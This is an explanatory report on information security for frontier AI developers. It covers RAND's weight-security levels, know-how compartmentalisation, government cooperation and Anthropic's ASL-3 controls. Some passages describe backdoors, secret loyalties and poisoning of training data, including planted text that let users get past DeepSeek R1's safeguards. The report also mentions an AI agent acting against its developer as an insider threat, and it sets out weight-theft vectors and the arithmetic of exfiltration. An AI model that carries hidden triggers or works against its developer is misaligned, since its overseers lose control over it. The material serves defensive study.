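# Securing leading U.S. AI developers: information security, internal controls and cooperation with government

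## What AI developers have to protect, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. American frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, find security flaws in other people's software and help with scientific research, so both governments and customers want them. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the developers' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

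Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning that customers send requests over the internet and get answers back while the model stays on machines the developer controls. Some companies also publish models for anyone to download, and guarding copies of those is pointless. Protecting a closed model is partly ordinary computer security. The rest concerns what a company's own staff can do with the model and how the company gets help from the government, which knows far more about espionage.

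### Four things to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. For a frontier model, they fill a file of several terabytes, and that file is the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want it. Reproducing the weights legitimately requires data, training methods and an enormous amount of computing, which cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to estimates RAND cited. Someone who steals the file needs only enough computers to run it and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

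The theft of model weights is also permanent. The owner still has the original and may not notice that a copy exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), websites can take down the copies of leaked weights they host, but a determined person will find another, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A developer can ban a customer who abuses a hosted model, but it cannot cut off access to a stolen one, repair it or see how people use it.

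RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. The count is based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of outright theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

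Algorithmic insights are the know-how for training a model efficiently. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, and are harder to guard than weights. Moving terabytes out of a building takes time and leaves traces, but a description of an architecture is small enough, as RAND pointed out, for an engineer to memorize. More people also need this know-how for their daily work. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, without having to access a model. Stolen know-how also stays useful for longer than stolen weights, because it helps a rival with every model it trains afterwards, while the weights give it a single model that will become outdated.

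Some of that know-how has been safe only because nobody wrote it down. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) compared it to the most advanced chip-making machines, whose blueprints are not much use without engineers who know what to do when a machine breaks. He added that companies now record more of this knowledge so that AI systems can use it, which also puts it where hackers can copy it.

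A model's integrity is intact if nobody has secretly altered it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, which ordinary performance tests will usually catch. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. A crude form of subversion gives the model a political slant. A subtler form is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful like writing insecure code. The paper also describes secret loyalties, in which a model would work toward an attacker's goals all the time without a trigger, as a possibility for the near future.

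An attacker can alter a model's behavior without breaking into any system. Developers collect training text in bulk from the internet, so it may be enough to plant the right text where they will collect it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put such text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly rose with model size. Frontier models are much larger, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The altered behavior is spread through the weights, so reviewers have no suspicious line of code to find.

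The remaining threat is that employees with legitimate access misuse a model without stealing or tampering with it. An employee might use it for something the company never approved, such as looking for vulnerabilities in another firm's network. The danger grows with the gap in capability between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that the most advanced models are those that companies are still testing or use only for their own research. Outsiders cannot see what staff do with these models, and a company may monitor its own engineers less closely than it monitors outside users.

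### The attackers

RAND ranks attackers by capability, and its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe the defenses that each rank calls for. The least capable attackers are opportunists, either hobbyists who try the same trick on thousands of targets or professionals who will put moderate effort into a target that looks easy. They exploit old software and weak passwords, and their tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

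Criminal groups have more money and can keep attacking a chosen victim. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class. An insider is already past the outer defenses and knows where the valuable things are. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insiders are dishonest from the start. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote jobs at American companies.

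States can do all of this and more. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and armed break-in. A leading intelligence service also holds stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the defender can't fix because it doesn't know about them. Once the service has paid for such tools, it can reuse them at little extra cost, so estimates of what a break-in would cost tend to make defenses look stronger than they are. How often states use the most exotic methods is disputed. The experts' estimates were similar for weaker attackers but varied widely for the strongest.

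It is also unclear how badly China, the strongest rival, wants the weights. According to Lohn, China, unlike the United States, has focused on spreading cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible rather than building the best one at any price. It blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had bought none of the advanced American chips that Washington had cleared for sale. But Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing, because the best models have begun to give an advantage in hacking. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that was good at finding security flaws and not open to the public. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it, and might also obtain Anthropic's backlog of thousands of unfixed flaws.

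These ranks overlap in practice, since a state may well recruit an insider or buy from criminals. Banerjee and Aarne add an attacker that fits none of them, an AI agent inside the company that acts against its developer's wishes. Such an agent has an insider's access without having been screened as a job applicant.

### Information security and internal controls

Information security prevents unauthorized people from getting into protected systems and protected data from getting out. For example, a company can set an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network that holds its model weights. This relies on the weights file being large. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take a little over three weeks to get out, which gives the company a chance to notice.

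Internal controls are the rules and technical checks that stop any one person or system from using, changing or releasing a model without authorization. They are meant for people who have legitimate access. Under two-party authorization, for instance, an engineer who wants to alter a model that customers are using must get a second person to approve the change. An egress limit would not prevent an unapproved change, because no data leaves.

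Insider and outsider threats overlap when an outsider steals an employee's password. The company's systems then treat the thief as that employee, so limits on what each employee can do also limit the thief. RAND sees this as a reason to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, even if a company trusts its staff.

### Why a developer's own interest falls short

Developers have plenty of reason to protect models worth billions of dollars, but they bear only part of the loss when protection fails. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals or banks, the hospitals and banks bear the damage from those attacks.

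Suppose a new safeguard would lower the chance of a theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. The developer has reason to pay up to $100 million for the safeguard, but it is worth $500 million when everyone's losses are counted. If it costs $300 million, a sensible company will turn it down even though the public would want it.

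The company's own share of the harm may be smaller still. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that the public may never hear of a hack, in which case users and national security suffer but the company does not. Meanwhile, a developer that tightens security sharply when its competitors do not will immediately slow its research and will ship later. Banerjee and Aarne observe that developers look after reliability well because outages cost them revenue and annoy customers the same day, while hidden tampering gets much less attention.

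Gekker and colleagues make the same argument about the most expensive defenses, where each further layer costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to society. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. Their reasoning about who bears the loss holds up without relying on their authority. They acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because they expect private money to enable developers to resist highly skilled attackers within two or three years and consider government indispensable only against the top operations of the strongest states.

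### What government has, and three ways to use it

Developers could raise money from investors, but they need government for some other things. Intelligence agencies collect classified information about who is planning to attack whom and how, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have no access to it. Government investigators can look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, while a commercial check usually covers only criminal records and past employment. Counterintelligence officers can follow a foreign spy before the spy reaches a company. Only government can compel every developer to follow the same rule, which would ease the problem Brundage describes by removing much of the penalty for going first.

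Four agencies hold most of these powers:

- The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; its AI Security Center and its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center trade information about threats with companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, though Lohn described it in April 2026 as understaffed after layoffs.
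- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and the theft of trade secrets, and leads counterintelligence inside the United States.
- The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities and helps write security guidelines.

The Commerce Department's center is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its NIST page. Older documents call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is small for its task. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report carried in November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

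Cooperation between these agencies and the developers can take three forms, the least demanding of which is sharing information. Agencies warn companies about the methods and targets of foreign intelligence services, and companies report what they find on their networks. The Cipher Brief article proposed classified briefings, like those that operators of critical infrastructure already receive, and an industry center where developers could warn one another. Both sides have reasons to hold back, since agencies have to protect their sources and companies don't want competitors to learn their weaknesses. Information sharing also does not fund the defenses needed to act on a warning.

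Government can also attach conditions to something a developer wants, such as a contract, a subsidy, or help with land and electricity for data centers. Lohn urged Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them such support. These conditions give developers more incentive to invest in security, but only if they want what the government is offering.

Developers also have legal duties under the first state laws, in California and New York, but Lohn found these too general about cyber defense and called for something more specific at the federal level. As an alternative if Congress does not act, he pointed to the Transportation Security Administration, which has imposed cybersecurity directives on pipelines and railways under both the Biden and Trump administrations. CISA has a similar role for information technology, and he thought it might be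 able to order developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches.

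## RAND's five security levels

Developers and their critics mostly describe AI security using the five levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop, by whatever means, so a system at SL3 can probably stop the third class. For each level, RAND also lists the minimum measures it estimates a system would need, which it calls a benchmark. A company can take nearly all of these measures and still fall short of the level, for example if it has forgotten a copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

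### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) first sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can put into a single operation. An OC1 operation is roughly one person with limited training, a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC5 is a thousand specialists whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years on up to $1 billion. These resources define the classes, and labels such as "amateur attempts" are only examples. The exception is insiders, who are in OC3 with criminal gangs even though they don't have $1 million. They are grouped together because defending against each takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

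RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, grouped into nine categories, consists of single techniques that bring a thief closer to stealing a model's weights. RAND included a technique if it could find a real case in which the technique had worked. It also included techniques that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few for which several experts said secret cases existed.

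The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. They were to imagine one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. These are five of RAND's 38 rows:

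| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A technique counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the theft, even if other steps remain. Each score describes a single attempt, so a score of 2 understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 percent.

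RAND used the scores to place each defense, roughly, at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the technique it is meant to stop. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for attackers below OC4, so by this rule a developer needs defenses against planted employees only from SL4 upward. RAND then adjusted the lists of defenses in further rounds with the experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
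|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after an easy target, with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only; physical security keys for login; break-in tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million; insiders | No direct reading of the weights; two-party authorization for changes to sensitive code; an insider-threat program |
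| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, with up to $10 million | An egress limit built into the hardware; confidential computing; a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the strongest states, with up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network or in a tamper-proof device; nobody alone with the system |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND describes the top level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

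### One copy of the weights, from SL1 to SL5

At SL1, a developer keeps its model weights encrypted in an ordinary cloud account. Only the groups of employees who need the weights can access them, and the system records which account opened them and when. The company trusts its staff to keep the weights on company machines, and the benchmark sets no limit on how many copies they make.

At SL2 the developer keeps the file on servers, never on laptops, and stores the encryption keys in a separate system. The whole development team may still have access. Researchers may still copy the file to another server for convenience, and RAND accepts that some of these copies may go untracked, provided the developer either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. The security team reviews new suppliers. These measures should stop a hacker looking for an easy target, but RAND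 calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

SL3 is where researchers would notice the difference. The developer keeps a few copies in centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else and that no other company shares. A new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 employees have the ability to make one. Suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer itself. Even authorized researchers can no longer simply open the file, and RAND offers three ways for them to work with it:

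- They can use a small set of approved functions, such as sending the model text and getting text back. The security team has to review these carefully. A function that returns one weight on request looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times will have the whole file.
- They can run any code they like on a protected server with a strict egress limit. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour.
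- They can work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection, as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. At most 50 people would have this kind of access.

The protection from the egress limit depends on how much data a thief needs. At 400 kilobytes an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes leave the server in a year, or a third of a percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests giving individual researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. But a thief doesn't need the full file. A model still works decently if each weight is rounded to four bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

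For a one-terabyte model, that leaves 100 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to get it out, but an intruder who had taken over all 50 accounts would need two months. The quota is a good defense against a lone insider, but if someone controls a whole team's accounts, it mostly gives the company more time to detect the theft through its monitoring.

RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), read the full weights and so fit none of the three arrangements. A developer that moved to SL3 would have to rebuild some of its researchers' tools, move them into the isolated room or do without them.

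At SL4 the developer stops trusting software to enforce these limits, because a leading intelligence service may have zero-days for any of it. The developer moves the copy to equipment that is physically separate from everything else, which RAND suspects standard cloud services can't provide. The egress limit is now physical and covers every outgoing connection. For instance, the developer could install cables with too little bandwidth to transmit more than 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. Requests to the model pass through simple, specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

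Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The processor generates the encryption key and never releases it, and only code the developer audited in advance can use the weights. Technicians strip the machines of cameras, speakers and wireless parts. Guards and electronic systems prevent even two people working together from reaching the equipment without someone else's approval. RAND's list also calls for auditing the code inside all the hardware, which makes the supply chain a serious obstacle. In 2024, network cards and AI chips were a particularly large gap. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review too, because it depends on so many other pieces of software.

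SL5 allows the copy of the weights to be kept in only two places. One is a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 gigabytes may leave each month, and only after several people have reviewed the data. The other is a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND took the idea for the device from hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys in the same way. Any model that serves customers would need such a device, because an isolated network can't answer requests from the internet. RAND knew of nobody who had built one for AI.

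At this level, the developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and it vets hardware suppliers just as strictly. It keeps no spare key to the weights, because any recovery procedure would give attackers another way in. If the company loses the key, it permanently loses that copy of the weights.

RAND also increases the number of independent layers of defense, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed. RAND's reason is again that a strong state is likely to get through some of the layers with zero-days.

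### What developers could do soon

In 2024 RAND named eight urgent priorities, mainly from SL3, and thought a determined company could achieve most of them within about a year. It advised developers to write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights, move all copies of them to a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access and harden the interfaces those people use. It also recommended running an insider-threat program, building several layers of defense and hiring skilled outsiders to attack the developer's systems. The eighth priority was confidential computing, which RAND considered harder. The AI chips of the time did not protect against someone who could physically tamper with them, but the experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was worth pursuing. RAND found that frontier developers had not fully put these measures in place.

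RAND wrote that SL5, the level for defending against the strongest states, was not possible at the time and that the critical measures might take about five years, which means 2029 for a company that had started immediately. The measures it named were physical bandwidth limits, the sealed device and isolated networks for training and research. RAND had left out anything that required novel research, so the delay comes mostly from engineering and construction.

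Money alone would not get a developer to SL5, because the government controls some of what the level requires. The developer would need a list of hardware suppliers that the intelligence agencies trust, the agencies' advice on tamper-proof enclosures, and counterintelligence support for staff whom a foreign intelligence service might threaten or extort. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the White House lead a two-to-three-year effort to make SL5 an available option. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also addresses this level.

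### Protecting know-how

The 2024 levels apply only to weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a second RAND scale for the know-how behind the models. It notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a few years of such methods could make up for a considerable shortage of chips, but it would still need data, engineers and some chips of its own. The value of stolen know-how therefore depends a great deal on who has it.

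SL2 requires model weights to stay on servers, which rules out whole categories of attack. That rule can't be applied to an idea, because people can leak it in conversation, where egress limits have no effect. The workshop participants pointed to the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

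Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier report. The six new ones are mostly about people and rooms:

- former employees who take what they know to a rival
- elicitation, or drawing someone out in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model collect secrets and pass them on

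The company's own AI tools can also leak secrets between teams, for example when a coding assistant can read the whole codebase. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

The main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the part of a secret they need. The levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, make these divisions steadily stricter. At ISL1, a researcher who has found a better way to train models works almost as she did before. The company monitors important machines for intrusions and runs its internal AI tests on private systems. At ISL2, she shares the method only with the teams that need it. Her laptop is encrypted, and she goes through a formal exit procedure when she leaves the company.

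At ISL3, a researcher marks her write-up with a sensitivity label, and only people on that compartment's access list can open it. She can't plug in a memory stick or use her own phone or computer for the work, and software monitors her account for unusual behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could do all this and still be recognizable as a company, since defense contractors already work this way.

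At ISL4, a researcher's workplace would feel more like an intelligence agency. She works in a room shielded against radio signals and eavesdropping, and she can't use an AI coding assistant that runs on outside machines. The company restricts her foreign travel, reviews what she publishes and requires her to report certain relationships. It may also plant false details in documents to trace leaks. At ISL5 she needs a government-style clearance, works only at approved sites, and may have to live at one. She can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule would hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, a difficulty the report acknowledges.

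Several of the experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state. The experts disagreed less than it seemed about the burden on research. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that the burden would be heavy, and those who stressed the burden mostly accepted that the threat was real. They differed on whether a particular company's secrets justified that burden.

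A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 and suggest that a company might reasonably combine WSL4 for its weights with ISL2 for its know-how. Guarding only the know-how makes less sense, because stolen weights reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Objections to the scale

The scores are less precise than they look. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 techniques, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the estimates they thought were wrong. For the 2026 report, the experts gave each technique a yes or no, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score in that report may reflect how many experts agreed more than how likely the attack is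 to work.

The experts also agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued over details at SL3. Above SL3, RAND heard opinions ranging from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also had a heated debate over egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and inexpensive and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones matter most, and a company with a limited budget needs to know the latter.

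RAND argues that estimates based only on publicly known attacks would miss most of the best ones, which some of the people it interviewed had seen. That is a good reason to ask experts, and RAND threw out any estimate that a documented case contradicted, but the experts' answers are still judgments rather than measurements. The lists for SL1 to SL3 rest on familiar attacks and fairly broad agreement, but those for SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses, and a company that relies on them should leave a margin for error.

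A rating also depends on how much the assessor is allowed to see. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team that gets the system's design, source code and employee credentials, so that it can test what an insider could do. Someone who rates a company from its published policies has none of this access. Outside assessment is even harder at SL4, because the developer treats the details of its defenses as sensitive and hides some monitoring systems even from most employees. A company that had reached SL4 would therefore find it hard to prove this to the public.

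Companies can also use RAND's levels without adopting the specific measures listed for each. Google's safety framework sets security goals for some dangerous capabilities "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and explains that this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its specific measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the qualifier vague. RAND did allow for this use, though, saying that its benchmarks were neither a standard nor a compliance regime and that a company could reach the same goal by somewhat different means. But once a company departs from the listed measures, its rating becomes a prediction about how an attack would go, which outsiders can do little to check without access like that of RAND's test team.

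The scale is also limited to theft of the weights, so it leaves out techniques, such as poisoning training data, that don't help anyone steal them. A developer could meet every SL5 measure and still release a model with a backdoor. Some of the measures would help against tampering. One is to regularly compare security software with a clean reference copy, a check that RAND notes developers could extend to the rest of the system.

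AI itself may be the biggest problem for the scale. RAND scored attackers as they were in 2024 and put an asterisk beside the techniques it thought could change very quickly: tricking employees, cracking passwords and the five attacks specific to AI systems. It put no asterisk beside finding zero-days, where AI has since made a great difference. Anthropic's bug-finding model Mythos did not stay unusual for long. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested another developer's model, which scored 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). The second model also completed a 32-step simulation from start to finish in two of ten attempts.

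The institute suggested that such skill may be a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, a developer can't easily build a strong model that lacks it, and models that anyone can download will have it too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap between closed and downloadable models on hacking tasks as real but narrowing.

RAND scored finding and using a zero-day at 1 for amateurs, 2 for opportunistic professionals and 4 for criminal groups. Under RAND's rule, if cheap AI raises the amateurs' score to 2, measures against unknown flaws belong at SL1. If AI gives a criminal gang a steady supply of zero-days, which in 2024 was realistic mainly for states, the two layers of defense at SL3 may no longer stop that gang.

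How much AI helps each class of attacker is less certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated that the AI of the time increased the expected harm in nearly all the attack scenarios it modeled. It estimated a decrease in two scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, apparently because AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Some of these estimates came from language models standing in for human experts. All of them predate the 2026 test results, and the two estimated decreases are probably the most out of date.

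RAND defined its classes of attackers by what they can do, so a hobbyist whose AI does the work of ten professionals is an OC3 attacker. The definition of SL3 stays the same, but more people can now mount the attacks it is meant to stop, and stopping them takes more measures. A developer that wants protection from criminals may need some of the measures RAND lists for SL4.

Some defenses also hold up well against an attacker with unlimited software flaws to exploit. Even a model that is very good at finding bugs can't make a cable carry more data or reach a computer that has no network connection. Most of these defenses are at SL4 and SL5, which is a reason to start on them early. Developers can use AI to look for flaws in their own systems too, and they have their newest models before anyone else does. RAND had expected this kind of search only from the large specialist teams of SL4 and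 SL5, but a smaller company with a good model could now do some of it.

RAND has not yet updated the scores to reflect these changes. Its June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and expanded the appendix on attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the five attacker classes in 2026 with the same budgets and headcounts, but held their expert workshop in May 2025. Both sets of scores therefore describe attackers who did not have a model like Mythos.

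## Anthropic's weight protections and how outsiders rate them

Anthropic sets out its safety rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until early 2026, the policy required the company to move a model to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), with stronger protections, if the model reached a certain level of dangerous ability or if Anthropic could not show that the model was well short of it. Every model before May 2025 was at ASL-2, whose security measures were meant to stop opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to stop skilled attackers without state backing. It is a separate standard from RAND's similarly named SL3 and covers different attackers.

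Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed the higher level, but wanted to develop and test the protections before they became necessary. ASL-3 consists of measures to protect the model's weights from theft and measures to stop customers from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

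### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes four of them in some detail. The first is two-party authorization. An engineer who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs another person's approval. The permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open sessions to watch.

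The second control, binary allowlisting, prevents company computers from running any program that isn't on an approved list. The report says only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can still get in through a flaw in an approved program.

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing the code that its security depends on. Each change carries a cryptographic signature showing who made it, particular teams are responsible for the critical parts, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves engineers time, but someone who tampered with Claude might get bad code past one of the reviewers.

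The fourth control is an egress limit on the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and the control experimental, whereas the first three follow practice at other security-conscious companies. The company saw a benefit even before the limits were tight, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The report adds that the weights may eventually have to be kept on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits are a step toward this.

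Much of the remaining work resembles what other careful technology companies do. Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, sets up decoy systems to lure intruders and requires equivalent controls from partners that host its models. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security under the standard. When it activated the standard, the figure was 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" jobs.

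This is the company's own account. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, but the report does not include their findings. The report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, so some people or systems could still get around some of the controls when ASL-3 took effect.

### Which attackers the standard leaves out

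ASL-3 covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. It also covers state-sponsored groups whose attacks do not specifically target Anthropic. It excludes sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, state attackers who target the company, and any other group with comparable skills.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard's coverage of insiders shortly before activating it. Earlier versions of the policy included employees in general among the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders and excluded the sophisticated ones. That group includes employees with access to systems that process the weights, so ASL-3 might not have to stop an engineer who works on those systems every day, even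 one with no special skill at theft.

The timing looks bad, because Anthropic lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. But the change may well have made the policy more accurate. It is much harder to stop an engineer whose job involves the weights than an employee in another department, and a company that can't yet do it should say so. The change left unclear how many people the exemption covers. The cloud companies that host Anthropic's models also have staff who might be able to reach the weights. If those staff count as sophisticated insiders, the standard doesn't cover theft by hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic.

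RAND does not make this exception at SL3, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still be below SL3.

Leaving out state attackers made more sense when the main worry was weapons. ASL-3 was meant to keep a model that might help build a biological weapon away from people who could not otherwise build one, and a major power could build one without a stolen model. That reasoning doesn't apply to models that find security flaws, which Anthropic has had since 2026.

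### How much time an egress limit buys

Anthropic's 2025 report gives no figure for its egress limits, so the following numbers are hypothetical. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte (eight bits), would be an 8-trillion-bit file. Dividing that size by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to copy the file. The last column uses RAND's cautious assumption that a thief may need only a tenth of the file for it to be useful.

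| Cap on outgoing data | Time for the whole file | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, the theft is over before anyone reads the first alert. At the slowest, the security team has weeks to notice the unexplained flow of data and cut it off, and a thief caught on the fifth day has only about 5 percent of the file. The delay helps only if the company's monitoring detects the transfer in time. Anthropic's systems look for unusual amounts of outgoing data, so a patient thief would try to stay below the amount that sets off an alarm.

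An April 2026 incident gives some idea of how long detection can take. Contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route was open for several weeks, Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, and Anthropic found out through an outside tip. It then cut off access within 90 minutes. The comparison with weight theft is loose, because the contractors could use the models but never reached the weights, which are monitored much more closely. But if a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, a cap of 10 megabits per second would be too high to prevent it, while a cap of 1 megabit per second would protect most of the file.

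A low cap is hard to keep because answers to customers are outbound traffic too. If a million people are reading answers at once and the model sends each of them 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes per token, the traffic comes to 1.6 gigabits per second before formatting or encryption. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic could copy out the whole file in under an hour and a half. A cap of 1 megabit per second would leave room for about 600 users at a time.

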